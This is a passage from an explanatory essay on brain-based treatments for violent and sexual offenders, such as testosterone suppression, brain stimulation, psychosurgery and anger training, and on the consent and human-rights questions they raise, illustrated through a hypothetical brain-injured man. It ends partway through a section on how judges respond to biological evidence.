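Drugs that suppress testosterone affect their intended target much more reliably. Degarelix, a treatment for prostate cancer, blocks the hormonal signal that makes the testicles produce testosterone. In *Effect of Gonadotropin-Releasing Hormone Antagonist on Risk of Committing Child Sexual Abuse*, Landgren, Malki and colleagues (2020) gave 52 men with paedophilic disorder who had contacted a Swedish helpline either a single dose of degarelix or a placebo. Testosterone fell to castration levels in the men who received the drug.

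The researchers measured risk with a score from 0 to 15 rather than by counting offences. The score was based on the men's attraction to children, sexual preoccupation, self-regulation and empathy, and on how likely the men thought they were to act if they could get away with it. After two weeks the average score had fallen from 7.4 to 4.4 on degarelix and from 7.8 to 6.6 on placebo, a difference of 1.8 points in the drug's favour. The researchers had decided in advance that a reduction of five points would be clinically significant.

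A man attracted to children scored an extra point if the attraction distressed him, so feeling less distressed could lower his risk score. The improvement was mostly in attraction and preoccupation. Self-regulation and empathy, which might also affect whether a man acts on a desire, did not improve. The trial was blinded, but 22 of 25 men on degarelix had a reaction at the injection site, compared with one of 26 on placebo, so many men could probably guess which they had received. That makes their answers about their own desires less trustworthy.

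The degarelix trial is good evidence that the drug quickly reduces sexual preoccupation in men who want that. It is very weak evidence about how much abuse the drug prevents, because it lasted ten weeks and only five of the men reported a previous conviction for a sexual offence involving physical contact. Two men on the drug went to hospital with suicidal thoughts, though one had reported such thoughts before the injection. A brain scan can't show how much abuse a drug prevents either. *Pharmacological Interventions in Paraphilic Disorders* describes a patient whose amygdala, a region involved in emotion, responded less to erotic images after he took a related drug. This agrees with his own report of reduced arousal, but it doesn't show how he behaved.

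### The prison service in England and Wales

Prisons in England and Wales offer voluntary treatment with SSRIs and testosterone-lowering drugs to men with sexual convictions who have intrusive sexual thoughts or urges they find hard to control. Lievesley, Hocken and colleagues (2026) report in *Pathways to Effective Treatment for Individuals Convicted of Sexual Offences* that the service began at Whatton prison in 2009 and now operates in 12 prisons.

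*Medical Management of Problematic Sexual Arousal for People With a Sexual Conviction* (Winder, Grubin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 16 years of results. In the best evaluation, scores on a sexual compulsivity questionnaire fell by about 30% over three months, both in men taking SSRIs and in men taking anti-androgens, which counteract testosterone. An unmedicated comparison group showed no significant change. But the men were not randomly assigned to these groups. The medicated men had asked for help, perhaps when their symptoms were at their worst, while the comparison group were new arrivals who had not been referred for treatment. Prison is also a poor setting for testing whether a drug stops a man from abusing children, because he has no access to children there.

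The harms can be serious. Lievesley and colleagues list breast growth, weight gain, weaker bones and suicidality among the effects of anti-androgens, although these usually reverse within weeks of stopping. SSRIs can cause fatigue and sexual problems. Winder and colleagues add that some men use sexual arousal to cope with past trauma, and that suppressing that arousal can bring the trauma to the surface and make self-harm more likely. Drug and psychological treatments can also conflict. One psychological programme for these prisoners includes guided masturbation with ammonia as an unpleasant stimulus, which is confusing for someone taking a drug that makes orgasm difficult.

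People disagree about what the service is for. Winder and colleagues put the patient's wellbeing first and treat a lower risk to others as a welcome secondary result. BMJ Group's *Medication in men who have committed sex offences* also describes it as treatment for a health problem rather than for reoffending. The UK government's *More sex offenders given chemical suppressants* (2025) presents the drugs as a way to cut reoffending. It announces an expansion to 20 prisons that would give about 6,400 offenders access, while Winder and colleagues estimate that around 3,750 prisoners might benefit. In August 2026, Gibraltar Broadcasting Corporation's *'Constructive discussions' with UK over measures being explored to tackle sexual offences* cited a Guardian report that the pilot would grow from ten prisons to 20 in November, and that ministers were reconsidering plans to explore compulsory treatment.

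If the aim is wellbeing, a fall in distressing thoughts is a success. If the aim is fewer victims, the government needs to compare convictions over several years after release between similar men who did and did not take the drugs. It also needs to know why each man offended, because a man who rapes to humiliate someone may still want to do so after his sex drive has gone. According to the BBC's *Chemical castration for sex offenders to be trialled in 20 prisons*, the drugs accompany psychiatric work on other causes of sexual offending, such as a desire for power and control.

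### Stimulants and Swedish conviction records

Medication for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), by contrast, has good data on crime but less certainty about the cause. Most of these drugs are stimulants that increase the action of dopamine and noradrenaline, which may improve attention and restraint. Lichtenstein, Halldner and colleagues (2012), in *Medication for Attention Deficit–Hyperactivity Disorder and Criminality*, used national registers to follow more than 25,000 Swedes with ADHD from 2006 to 2009. They compared each person's convictions while on medication with that person's convictions while off it. Men's rate of crime was 32% lower while on medication, and women's was 41% lower.

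Comparing people with themselves over time removes the influence of anything that stays the same, such as their genes or childhoods, but not of things that change. A man who loses his job and starts drinking may stop collecting his prescription and start stealing, in which case missing his medication did not cause the thefts.

A randomised trial avoids that problem. Asherson and colleagues (2023) gave 200 prisoners aged 16 to 25 with ADHD in British prisons either a long-acting stimulant or a placebo for eight weeks, and the drug did not reduce their symptoms more than the placebo. The trial doesn't refute the Swedish finding, because eight weeks in prison may not show what the drug would do over years outside, but it makes it harder to assume that medication explains the whole difference. Stimulants can also reduce appetite, disturb sleep and raise blood pressure. They would be a speculative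 choice for Doyle, whose difficulties began with a fall in his forties.

### Stimulating the brain

In transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS), a device passes a weak current between electrodes on the scalp. The current can make neurons somewhat more or less ready to fire, but it does not make them fire. Researchers hope that extra activity in the frontal lobes will strengthen self-control.

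In *Stimulation of the Prefrontal Cortex Reduces Intentions to Commit Aggression*, Choy, Raine and Hamilton (2018) gave 81 healthy adults one session of real or sham stimulation. The next day, the volunteers read stories about a physical and a sexual assault and rated how likely they would be to act as the attacker did. Those who had received real stimulation gave lower ratings, but they were no less aggressive on a task in which they could stick pins in a picture of a doll representing someone close to them. Neither measure closely resembles breaking a stranger's jaw. People reading quietly also have time to consider what they ought to do, which Doyle did not have.

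Sergiou, Santarnecchi and colleagues (2022) studied a more relevant group, 50 men in forensic care who were dependent on alcohol or drugs. The men received real or sham stimulation for 20 minutes twice a day for five days, aimed at the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the area most often implicated in the cases of aggression after brain injury. Afterwards the stimulated men reported less reactive aggression and were less aggressive in a computer game. In the game, a supposed opponent takes some of the points a player earns, and the player can retaliate by taking points from the opponent. The researchers did not report whether the men later hit anyone.

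The brain recordings from this trial do not establish that stimulation made the men more empathic. Stimulation increased an electrical response to pictures of victims, and Haveman and colleagues include such results when they write that stimulation can increase "neural empathic responding" in offenders. But the men did not score higher on an empathy questionnaire, and the larger response might reflect either concern for the victims or only closer attention to the pictures.

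Results from healthy people may not carry over to offenders. In *Stimulating the criminal brain* (2020), Hofhansel, Regenbogen and colleagues found that stimulating the prefrontal cortex affected offenders and a comparison group differently. Doyle might differ from both groups, because scar tissue and old skull fractures can alter the path of the current. The usual side effects are mild, such as itching and tingling. Haveman and colleagues think stimulation might eventually lead to earlier release from prison, but they call for more research first.

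Deep brain stimulation is far more drastic. Surgeons have implanted electrodes in the posterior hypothalamus to treat severe aggression that medication had failed to control. Many of these patients had profound intellectual disabilities and injured themselves and their carers. Gouveia and colleagues (2023) pooled cases from several hospitals and found that 91% of patients improved. That is impressive for people who had run out of options, but there was no comparison group with the stimulator switched off, and the hopes of families who had agreed to brain surgery may have influenced how improvement was judged.

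The operation can cause bleeding or infection. Tesink also describes studies of people with Parkinson's disease who became apathetic or hypersexual after deep brain stimulation, and one in which patients were more impulsive and self-centred three months after it began. Surgeons treating Parkinson's disease aim at other parts of the brain, so Doyle might not change in the same ways. But becoming more impulsive would be especially bad for him.

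### Teaching people to stop and check

Cognitive behavioural programmes try to change the thoughts that lead to an act. In Becoming a Man, a Chicago programme for teenage boys, a leader gives one boy a ball and tells his partner he has 30 seconds to get it. Nearly all the boys fight for it. The leader then asks why nobody asked for the ball, and often the boy who had it says he would have handed it over. The exercise reveals a false belief about what the other person wants.

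*Thinking, Fast and Slow?* (Heller, Shah and colleagues, 2017) describes two randomised trials of the programme. Participation reduced arrests for violent crime by 45–50% while the programme lasted. Looking for the mechanism, the researchers found some evidence that the boys had learned to slow down and consider whether their first reading of a situation was right, but no sign that they had gained self-control, "grit" or social skills. The effect on arrests did not clearly last after the programme ended, and adolescents in Chicago schools are very different from a middle-aged man with frontal scars. Still, the researchers measured conduct, included a proper comparison and seriously tried to test the explanation.

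Talking treatments can also fail. England and Wales ran the Sex Offender Treatment Programme, which used cognitive behavioural methods in groups, for years. Mews, Di Bella and Purver evaluated it for the Ministry of Justice in 2017, comparing 2,562 men who had taken part with more than 13,000 similar prisoners who had not. Over an average of about eight years, 10.0% of the treated men committed another sexual offence, compared with 8.0% of the others. Hidden differences between the groups might explain the gap, but a programme that worked well should have produced the opposite result. Lievesley and colleagues report that 90% of the men in their sample whose treatment history was known had completed a psychological programme, usually this one. Many had therefore gone on to medication after a course that probably did them little good.

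Rehabilitation after brain injury uses some of the same methods, adapted for people who forget things, tire easily or don't notice their own anger rising. Hart, Brockway and colleagues (2017) compared eight sessions of anger self-management training with eight sessions of education and general support in 90 people with moderate or severe brain injuries. On a questionnaire about how easily they become angry, 68% of the trained group improved substantially, against 47% of the comparison group, and the difference remained eight weeks later. Two other anger measures showed no such difference.

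Relatives judged that the trained group had changed more overall, but their detailed ratings of anger did not differ significantly between the groups. A patient who has learned to talk about his anger may describe himself more favourably without shouting any less at home. The trial did not measure assaults. Even so, it tested people with Doyle's kind of injury, used a demanding comparison and carried little physical risk, so it is more useful to him than anything the stimulation research has produced.

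### Taking the lead away

A society can also use brain science to prevent violence without treating any offender. Lead resembles calcium closely enough to enter nerve cells and disturb the signals that calcium controls, and children's developing brains are especially vulnerable. In a long-running study in Cincinnati, adults with higher blood lead levels in childhood had less grey matter in parts of the frontal lobes and more arrests for violent offences.

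Children in poor neighbourhoods often have both more lead in their homes and more crime around them, so a link between lead and violence doesn't prove that lead caused the violence. In *Life after Lead*, Billings and Schnepel (2018) made a better comparison using children in Charlotte, North Carolina, who qualified for help if two blood tests showed lead above a set level. They compared these children with others whose first test was above that level and whose second was just below it. Qualifying families received advice, medical follow-up and home inspections, and some had lead removed from their homes. Their children later had fewer school suspensions and arrests than the comparison group, even though they had started with slightly more lead in their blood. Because the help came as a package, removing lead may not explain all of the improvement.

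Treating children after they had been exposed to lead did much less. Rogan and colleagues (2001) gave 780 children with raised lead levels either a placebo or succimer, a drug that binds to lead so the body can excrete it. Succimer lowered the lead in the children's blood, but three years later those who took it did no better than the placebo group on tests of thinking and behaviour, perhaps because the damage had already happened.

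The size of lead's effect on crime is uncertain. Higney, Hanley and Moro (2022), in *The Lead-Crime Hypothesis*, combined earlier studies and found signs that researchers had been more likely to publish large effects. After correcting for this, they estimated that falling exposure to lead accounts for 7–28% of the decline in American homicide. That is well below some earlier claims, but few treatments for offenders could match it. Removing old lead paint and pipes also protects children's health, so it would be worth doing even if the effect on crime were at the bottom of that range. It doesn't require predicting which children will become violent or giving anyone a drug.

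### A plan for Doyle

Doyle's scan shows scarring that could fit at least three different accounts of his violence:

- He sees threats that are not there. He hit the driver because he believed the man had a knife.
- He sees the situation correctly but can't hold back. He knew his brother-in-law was only arguing about a loan, and regretted the punch at once.
- He has found that hitting people works. He wanted his brother-in-law to stop asking about the money, and he did stop.

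These accounts call for different treatments. Practice in checking what someone is holding would help with the knife, but not with the loan. If Doyle can't hold back, he needs to learn to notice the early signs of anger and leave the room. If he hits people to get his way, a calming drug might do little, and he would need a reason to stop, such as the prospect of losing his job. More than one account may be true, and the way to find out is to ask Doyle and the people he hit what he believed and wanted each time.

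Before adding a treatment, a doctor should look for simpler causes, including pain, poor sleep, alcohol and Doyle's current medicines. Logan and colleagues point out that drugs that imitate dopamine, such as ropinirole for restless legs, can cause risk-taking and poor impulse control. If Doyle were taking one, stopping it safely might help more than anything else.

Otherwise, the best first choice is probably anger management training designed for people with brain injuries, if he agrees to it, along with a few months without driving. Sertraline would be reasonable if he were also depressed, but the Australian trial gives little reason to prescribe it for violence alone. He should not have brain stimulation outside a research trial.

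Judging whether the plan works is difficult because Doyle has hit people only three times in about a year. If such assaults happened at random at an average rate of three a year, the chance of none in *t* years would be e^(−3*t*), which is 47% for three months, 22% for six months and 5% for a year. A useless treatment would therefore have nearly an even chance of looking successful after three months. Doyle is also likely to start treatment just after a bad spell, when we would expect some improvement anyway.

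His psychologist should therefore also count more frequent events, such as shouting, shoving and storming out. The measurements below could start six weeks before the training and continue for a year after it. Doyle should stop driving straight away for safety, and the first six weeks would then also show how much that change achieves by itself.

| Measure | Source | What it would help to establish |
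|---|---|---|
| Assaults, threats and lesser outbursts | Weekly tally by his sister and his manager | Whether his conduct has improved |
| Reactions to short films of ambiguous encounters | Psychologist | Whether he is less quick to see a threat |
| Ability to stop a habitual response | Computer test | Whether his restraint has improved |
| Arguments he faced and how each one ended | Doyle's diary, checked with his sister | Whether he handles quarrels better or merely has fewer of them |
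| Sleep, pain and alcohol | Doyle's diary and his doctor | Whether something other than the training explains a change |

Doyle's conduct should count most in judging whether the training has worked. If he does better on the films but still shoves a delivery driver, it has not worked well enough. If the outbursts stop but he still sees knives in the films, he may have learned to walk away from threats he wrongly believes are real. That would be a good result, though his psychologist would want to know what he does when he can't walk away. A second structural scan would be almost no help, because the scars would look the same in either case.

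Doyle's view of the problem will affect whether he does any of the work. If he thinks he defended himself against a man who might have had a knife, he may see no reason to practise looking twice. The psychologist could start with something Doyle already wants, such as keeping his job or driving again.

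## Setting limits on what the state may do to a brain

Unlike anger training, an operation on Doyle's brain would not need his cooperation. In psychosurgery, a surgeon destroys or disconnects brain tissue to change how someone behaves. American doctors had promoted it as a remedy for violence, and in the early 1970s a Michigan court had to decide whether the state could operate on a man it had locked up.

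After the Detroit riots of 1967, the neurosurgeons Vernon Mark and William Sweet and the psychiatrist Frank Ervin suggested in a letter to a medical journal that brain dysfunction might help explain why certain people had rioted. They wanted research to find and treat people with "low violence thresholds". In *Violence and the Brain* (1970), Mark and Ervin described using electrodes to locate a faulty area of the brain and then destroying a small part of it. The Harvard Crimson's *Mindbending Controversy* reports that an agency of the US Justice Department gave the doctors $188,000 in 1971 to study the biology of crime.

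Two patients in the book did badly. Thomas R., an engineer, first agreed to surgery while electrodes in his brain were putting him into a relaxed state that he compared to floating on a cloud. Two years after the operation, a veterans' hospital declared him totally disabled. Julia S. became less violent, but a nurse who had known her before said she gave up the guitar and became suicidal. Two cases can't show how often such harm occurs, but according to the Crimson, the doctors admitted their patients had gained no long-term benefit.

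### Louis Smith's consent

Louis Smith was 18 when a Michigan court committed him to Ionia State Hospital in 1955 as a "criminal sexual psychopath". Prosecutors had charged him with murdering and raping a student nurse, but he never stood trial. Seventeen years later, Ernst Rodin and Jacques Gottlieb, doctors at a state clinic, planned to compare surgery on the amygdala with a drug that counteracts testosterone in 24 men held under the same law. Smith was the only suitable candidate for the surgery.

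Smith signed a consent form. Surgeons would put fine wires into his brain, record its activity and stimulate it to see whether they could trigger violent or sexual urges. If they found an abnormal area, they would destroy it. The form included a warning that the current might make him want to attack someone, and a promise to try to have enough people there to control him. Two committees that Rodin had set up approved the plan. Slovenko, who sat on the committee that reviewed Smith's consent, recounts in *Psychosurgery* (1973) that Smith had shown no violent outbursts in all his years of confinement.

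Even Mark objected when Rodin told him that the clinic would operate on men without epilepsy. He said it had no ethical right to do so. Rodin replied that Mark's own book had misled people about how far the findings applied.

Gabe Kaimowitz, a legal aid lawyer, heard about the operation, told a newspaper and sued. The state withdrew its approval, and the judges of the Wayne County Circuit Court ruled that Smith's detention was unconstitutional and ordered his release. Because the state could still revive the project, they also ruled, in *Kaimowitz v. Department of Mental Health for the State of Michigan* (1973), that a detained patient could not consent to such an operation.

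The judges held that valid consent has to be competent, informed and voluntary, and they thought Smith's situation undermined all three. Other people had made nearly every decision for him for 17 years, and he testified that it was extraordinary for a doctor to ask what he wanted. Doctors knew too little about what the operation would do to inform him properly. He also depended on the staff for everything from a lamp in his room to a picnic with his family, and he might have to cooperate with them to get out. Smith said he had agreed partly to show that he was cooperative.

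In January 1973 Smith told the committee that he would want the operation even if he were free, provided tests showed it would help. Once the court ordered his release, he withdrew his consent. This suggests that confinement had influenced his choice, but Slovenko mentions that Smith may have changed his mind because he had by then read several articles and a book about psychosurgery and better understood the risks.

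The court's argument about information is too broad. If uncertainty makes informed consent impossible, a free person could not volunteer for a very uncertain operation either. The argument about pressure is better, although the clinic's side pointed out that 13 other men at Ionia had written to say they did not want the surgery. If they could refuse, perhaps Smith could have refused too. The judges answered that there was no evidence anyone had tried to get those men to agree.

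The judges also relied on the US Constitution. They reasoned that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, must also protect the ability to form ideas, and that psychosurgery can damage this ability by blunting emotion and memory. They also held that the right to privacy covers the mind. These are strong reasons not to force surgery on anyone, but it is less clear why they should stop a man from choosing it, since people can often waive their rights. This part of the ruling therefore seems to depend on the finding that Smith's choice was not free.

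Utah protects belief in God more directly, by making it a crime to use psychiatric treatment, including lobotomy, to change that belief, according to *International Legal Approaches to Neurosurgery for Psychiatric Disorders*. C. S. Lewis feared that a government might treat Christianity as a disease, and would presumably have welcomed this law.

The Michigan ruling covered only experimental psychosurgery on patients held by the state against their will. Such patients could still consent to accepted operations, such as the removal of a tumour, and the judges acknowledged that psychosurgery might one day become one. The decision came from a trial court and did not bind courts in other states, but a California appeals court, in *Aden v. Younger*, called it "instructive and persuasive". Surgeons in other countries continued to perform psychosurgery. The National Research Council's *Understanding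 and Preventing Violence, Volume 2* (1994) describes three favourable reports from 1988 on surgery for violent or sexual behaviour. One covered more than 600 patients, and none had an untreated comparison group.

### Offering release in exchange for treatment

Under most current proposals, the state would offer neurointerventions to offenders. Tesink expects that states would make the offer alongside a prison sentence, and would either shorten the term of those who accept or make acceptance a condition of early release.

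Suppose Doyle is serving 18 months, and the prison offers to release him after nine if he takes a course of tDCS, the weak current through the scalp. One way to judge whether the offer is coercive is to ask what happens if he refuses. If he serves the 18 months he would have served anyway, the prison has given him an extra option. But if the judge would normally have imposed nine months, and doubled the term to get Doyle to accept treatment, the offer is a threat.

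The fair comparison is between the offer and what Doyle is entitled to, which may differ from what he would actually get if he refused. Smith would probably have stayed in hospital if he had refused the surgery, so the chance of release may have looked like a benefit. But the court found that the state had no right to hold him, so the doctors could not fairly offer his freedom as a reward. Open-ended detention under the quarantine model creates a similar difficulty, because Doyle would have no fixed release date to compare with the offer and might reasonably fear that refusing would keep him detained for years longer.

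Even a fair offer can put a prisoner under heavy pressure. A psychiatrist who testified in Smith's case preferred the word "pressure" to "coercion", because pressure can exist without anyone applying it deliberately. He thought the pressure on patients at Ionia was so severe that doctors probably should not offer them experiments with high risks and doubtful benefits. On this view, the same pressure would matter less for an offer of eight sessions of anger training. Haveman and colleagues note that treatments already offered in forensic care may also feel coercive. Treating pressure alone as enough to invalidate consent would also mean giving up drug courts.

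### Whether altering a brain is worse than prison

Someone might accept that the offer is fair and still object that the state should not interfere with Doyle's mind. A common reply is that prison also interferes with minds. It can damage a person's mental health, yet few people think this alone makes prison wrong. *The right to mental integrity in the age of neurotechnology* (Ligthart, 2025) discusses two possible differences between prison and a neurointervention.

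One is intention. A judge who sends Doyle to prison may foresee that he will become depressed, but the sentence has not failed if he stays cheerful. Stimulation is meant to change him, so it has failed if he remains as quick to hit people as before. The philosophers Birks and Buyx argue that intended harm may be harder to justify than harm one merely foresees. If so, neurointerventions could face an objection that prison does not, even when the mental effects are equally bad. Shaw, another philosopher, suggests that effects may be more or less intended, and that the more the state intends an effect, the harder it may be to justify.

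Ligthart doubts that this distinction works well in human rights law. A state that interferes with someone's mind has to show that it is pursuing a legitimate aim, such as preventing crime, so acting on purpose is part of the justification. A right against intended effects alone would also not protect people from the depression that testosterone-lowering drugs can cause, since no doctor intends it. Nor can intention alone explain why stimulation would be worse than therapy or prison. A psychologist who teaches Doyle to control his anger intends to change his mind, and a judge who believes in retribution intends prison to be unpleasant.

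The other difference is how the change comes about. The legal scholars Bublitz and Merkel distinguish indirect interventions, which reach the brain through the senses, from direct ones, which do not. Doyle can think about what a psychologist tells him and reject it, but he can't do the same with an electric current applied to his brain. Critics such as Levy and Ryberg reply that people often have little control over indirect influences either. For example, months of noise and fear in a crowded prison could make Doyle jumpier without giving him any reason to change.

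Ligthart suggests that directness should affect how strong the state's justification must be, but not whether a person is protected at all. The less control an intervention leaves someone over his own mind, the stronger the reasons for it must be. This seems the best answer because it explains why a drug or an electric current normally needs more justification than a lesson, while allowing that a long spell in solitary confinement might be worse than mild stimulation.

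### Punishing someone whom treatment has changed

Tesink raises a problem that would arise even if Doyle accepted treatment gladly, which is that it might make the rest of his sentence unfair. The argument has five steps:

1. What links a person to his past self is an overlap of memories, beliefs, intentions and character traits, and this link can be stronger or weaker. Tesink takes this idea from the philosopher Derek Parfit.
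2. The weaker the link, the less blame the person now deserves for what his past self did.
3. A neurointervention against reoffending can weaken the link, and it targets the traits that matter most to blame, such as aggression and poor self-control.
4. Punishment should not exceed what the offender deserves. Most penal theories accept this limit, including many that aim at deterrence or reform.
5. After a successful neurointervention, part of the remaining sentence may therefore be undeserved, and a court may need to reduce it.

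Tesink imagines a violent man who receives a ten-year sentence, has the treatment and must then serve the remaining years. Parole might not help, because a parole board asks whether he is still dangerous, not how much punishment he still deserves. The state could wait to treat him until he had served his time, but he might hurt other prisoners in the meantime and might badly want the treatment now.

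Tesink acknowledges that time and therapy also change people, which may make long sentences hard to justify. But therapy usually works gradually, so more of the old connections are likely to survive. Michael Moore, who defends retribution, holds that the amount of blame is fixed when the crime takes place. Tesink replies that the state would still be punishing someone only weakly connected to the person who earned the punishment.

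Step 3 is the weakest. After a course of stimulation, Doyle would presumably still remember the punch, care about his sister and know how to run a stockroom. Tesink answers that a small change can greatly reduce blame if it affects the traits that led to the crime. But those traits matter to blame because they led to the crime, and later treatment can't change that. An embezzler who loses all interest in money is still to blame for what he stole, although there may be less reason to keep him in prison.

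The argument also has an odd result for Doyle. If a treatment fully restored his self-control, he would become less like the man in the car park and more like the man who climbed the ladder. Most people would probably say he had recovered, not that he had become someone else. Without relying on Parfit's theory, a judge could still release him early because he was no longer dangerous. Tesink accepts that the problem is much less serious for anyone who punishes only to prevent harm or deter crime.

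### A right to treatment

Rules that protect offenders from neurointerventions can also deprive them of help. Some legal scholars and philosophers argue that offenders may have a right to neurorehabilitation, meaning treatment that acts on the brain and helps them return to society. As Haveman and colleagues summarise the argument, European human rights law holds that prisoners should have opportunities to develop and to rejoin society, and that the state should restrict liberty as little as possible. If a safe brain treatment would let a prisoner leave sooner, withholding it would be hard to defend.

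This is a fair objection to banning all such treatment for prisoners, because a ban would deny them a choice that free people have. But the right depends on the treatment working, so for now it gives Doyle a better claim to ordinary rehabilitation than to a course of tDCS.

Haveman and colleagues also asked 16 people in the Netherlands what they thought about using neurotechnology in forensic care. Fourteen were clinicians, academics, ethicists or people with a background in law and ethics. The other two were "experts by experience", who draw on what they have lived through rather than professional training. The participants agreed that nobody should scan a person's brain to assess his risk without his consent. One practitioner would respect a refusal, but might then tell the patient that he could not leave until experts had assessed him.

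They disagreed about whether the state could ever impose brain stimulation. Some saw no reason to treat it differently from compulsory medication if the effects were similar. They agreed that stimulation should be voluntary for now because the evidence is so limited. One suggestion was to have a committee check whether patients with intellectual disabilities or certain psychological conditions were making a free choice. That might help, but two committees approved the operation on Smith.

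One expert by experience thought people feared having the technology used against them more than they hoped to benefit from it. Another said they felt somewhat less resistance after the discussion. The researchers found participants through their own networks and LinkedIn, and only two spoke from personal experience, so the study shows which worries come up but not what offenders in general would accept.

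### What the rules require

The European Convention on Human Rights does not mention mental integrity, but the European Court of Human Rights treats it as part of the right to respect for private life in Article 8. So far, the Court has applied the idea to harms such as bullying, threats and damage to reputation. An interference has to be "sufficiently adverse" to count, but the Court has not said exactly what that means for the mind. The threshold for the body is low, since even taking a cheek swab without consent is enough.

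Ligthart proposes that the right should cover any significant interference with someone's mind, whether or not it does harm. A right against harmful interference only might not protect a person whose brain was secretly stimulated to make him happier or less aggressive.

Article 8 lets a state interfere with the right if the interference has a basis in law and is necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim, such as preventing crime. Severe mistreatment falls under a separate ban on torture and on inhuman or degrading treatment, which allows no exceptions. Doyle could therefore challenge compulsory stimulation in a European court, but he might lose. There is very little case law on the subject.

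The UN Human Rights Council took a stricter line in *Neurotechnology and human rights* (2025), adopted without a vote as resolution 58/6. In the preamble, the Council emphasised that every neurotechnological intervention should require free, informed and explicit consent, which the person can withdraw at any time. In the operative part, it mainly asked an advisory committee to draft guidelines. UNESCO's member states also adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025.

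In an August 2026 report on neurotechnology in the justice system, UN Secretary-General António Guterres recommends that governments prohibit compulsory or coercive brain stimulation, lie detection and prediction, along with attempts to decode thoughts or intentions (Inside BCI, *UN Secretary-General recommends banning coercive use of neurotechnology in justice systems*, 2026). The report also covers data that people produce outside the justice system. According to Global Issues' *Could your brain data be used against you?* (2026), brain signals from a gaming headset could one day become evidence against the person who wore it.

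| Rule | What it asks for | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| European Convention on Human Rights, Article 8 | Lawful, necessary and proportionate grounds for interfering with mental integrity | Yes, on countries that have joined |
| International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, Articles 7 and 17 | No cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment, and respect for privacy, which includes personal integrity | Yes, on countries that have joined |
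| EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, Article 3 | Respect for physical and mental integrity | Yes, on EU institutions, and on member states when they apply EU law |
| Human Rights Council resolution 58/6 (2025) | Consent to every neurotechnological intervention | No |
| UNESCO recommendation (2025) | Ethical standards for neurotechnology | No |
| UN Secretary-General's report (2026) | A ban on compulsory or coercive neurotechnology in the justice system | No |

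The binding rules leave states more room than the others do. A European government could impose treatment without consent if it had a good enough reason, which the Human Rights Council's wording would rule out. The resolution may not cover injections that lower testosterone, however, because it describes neurotechnology as connecting the brain to digital networks through "devices and procedures". Article 8 covers both neurotechnology and such injections. The Secretary-General's proposal would certainly forbid strapping electrodes to a prisoner who had refused them, but its effect on offers of early release would depend on which offers governments regarded as coercive.

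### Conditions for treating Doyle

Suppose the prison offers Doyle release after nine months instead of 18 in return for a course of tDCS in a research trial.

Judges who followed *Kaimowitz* would forbid experimental brain surgery on Doyle while the state was detaining him. They might allow a weak current through the scalp, which carries much less risk, but they would probably object to the early release. The *Kaimowitz* judges quoted the law professor Paul Freund, who thought that prison experiments should carry no promise of parole. Under that rule, Doyle could join the trial only if he would serve the same time whether or not he took part.

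Someone who thinks such offers can be fair would keep the early release. The judge would have to set the 18-month term before anyone mentioned treatment, and the prison could not treat Doyle worse for saying no.

Under Birks and Buyx's argument, the state would need a stronger justification for stimulating Doyle's brain than for a prison term with equally bad mental effects, because the stimulation would be intended to alter his mental states. Ligthart's approach would also count the directness of the method and any psychological harm against stimulation. To compel Doyle to have it, the state would have to show that nothing milder would work, which it could hardly do before he had tried anger training.

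Tesink would want a court to review Doyle's sentence after the treatment, even if he had only a few months left to serve. A supporter of neurorehabilitation would care more about whether he could get effective treatment at the start of his sentence, at the state's expense. The Dutch participants would, for now, let him decide, once someone had clearly explained the risks and what would happen if he refused.

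Under the UN's standard, Doyle could also change his mind partway through. If the current gave him headaches and he stopped after the third session, the prison would have to decide whether he could still go home at nine months. Unless it had promised in advance that he could, he might keep going just to get out.

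## What mechanistic descriptions do to the people who hear them

The judge, the prison staff and the parole board will read what an expert writes about Doyle's scan, but most of the people who decide what happens to him will never look at the scan itself. His family will hear a shorter version of what the expert wrote. The expert might write that Doyle "has frontal scarring that impairs inhibitory control", or that he "tends to hit out before he has checked what is going on". Both descriptions could be true. Psychologists have run many experiments on whether the first kind changes how people blame, punish and care for the person described. Some early results were dramatic, but several weakened when other researchers repeated the work with more people.

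### Hearing "his brain did it" as "he did not do it"

Monterosso, Royzman and Schwartz (2005), in *Explaining Away Responsibility*, asked college students and suburban residents about people who had behaved badly. Each story mentioned a possible cause, either physiological, such as a chemical imbalance, or something the person had lived through, such as abusive parents. The researchers also varied how many people with the same condition or experience behave that way, so the two kinds of cause could be equally strongly linked to the behaviour.

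The type of cause mattered more to participants than how strongly it was linked to the behaviour. When the cause was physiological rather than psychological, they excused people more readily, were more likely to call the behaviour "automatic", and were less likely to think that willpower or character played a part. Schwartz and Monterosso add in *Did Your Brain Make You Do It?* that a brain characteristic weakly linked to violence excused people more than a psychological factor strongly linked to it.

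They call this naive dualism, the belief that an act comes either from a person's intentions or from the physical laws that govern his brain, but not both. Someone who believes this hears "his brain did it" as "he did not do it". Some participants may have had a better reason for their answers. They may have thought a chemical imbalance was harder to resist than childhood abuse that ended years ago, because the imbalance is still there when someone acts.

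Nahmias, Coates and Kvaran (2007) made a cleaner comparison by describing the same determinism in two vocabularies. They asked people to imagine a world in which earlier events completely cause every decision. One version described the causes as chemical reactions and neural processes in people's brains, and the other described them as people's thoughts, desires and plans. *Communicating the Neuroscience of Psychopathy and Its Influence on Moral Behavior* (Blakey, Askelund and colleagues, 2017) reports that, among participants who had an opinion, 38% thought that people in the neural version had free will and could be responsible, compared with 85% for the psychological version.

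The decisions were equally inevitable in both versions, so determinism alone can't explain the gap. *Determinism vs. Reductionism* (2006) had already proposed that most people see a certain kind of mechanistic description, rather than determinism, as a threat to responsibility. This fits Nahmias's suggestion that people worry about their brains bypassing their beliefs and choices.

Talking about the brain does not always have this effect. *A Naturalistic Vision of Free Will* described to participants a brain-imaging technology that could predict people's decisions. If most people believed in a self separate from the brain, they should have said that such a machine was impossible or that it would rule out free will. Most said neither, which counts against Greene and Cohen's claim about what the public believes.

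### Judges and a psychopath's gene

Real judges also respond to biological explanations, though not very strongly. In 2012 Lisa Aspinwall, Teneille Brown and James Tabery surveyed 181 US state trial judges. *Neuroscientific and Genetic Evidence in Criminal Cases* (Guillen Gonzalez, Bittlinger and colleagues, 2019) describes the design. Every judge read about the same man, convicted of aggravated battery, and saw psychiatric testimony that he was a psychopath. Some judges also read that he had a low-activity version of MAOA, a gene that helps break down several of the brain's chemical messengers. The defence presented the testimony in some versions and the prosecution presented it in others.

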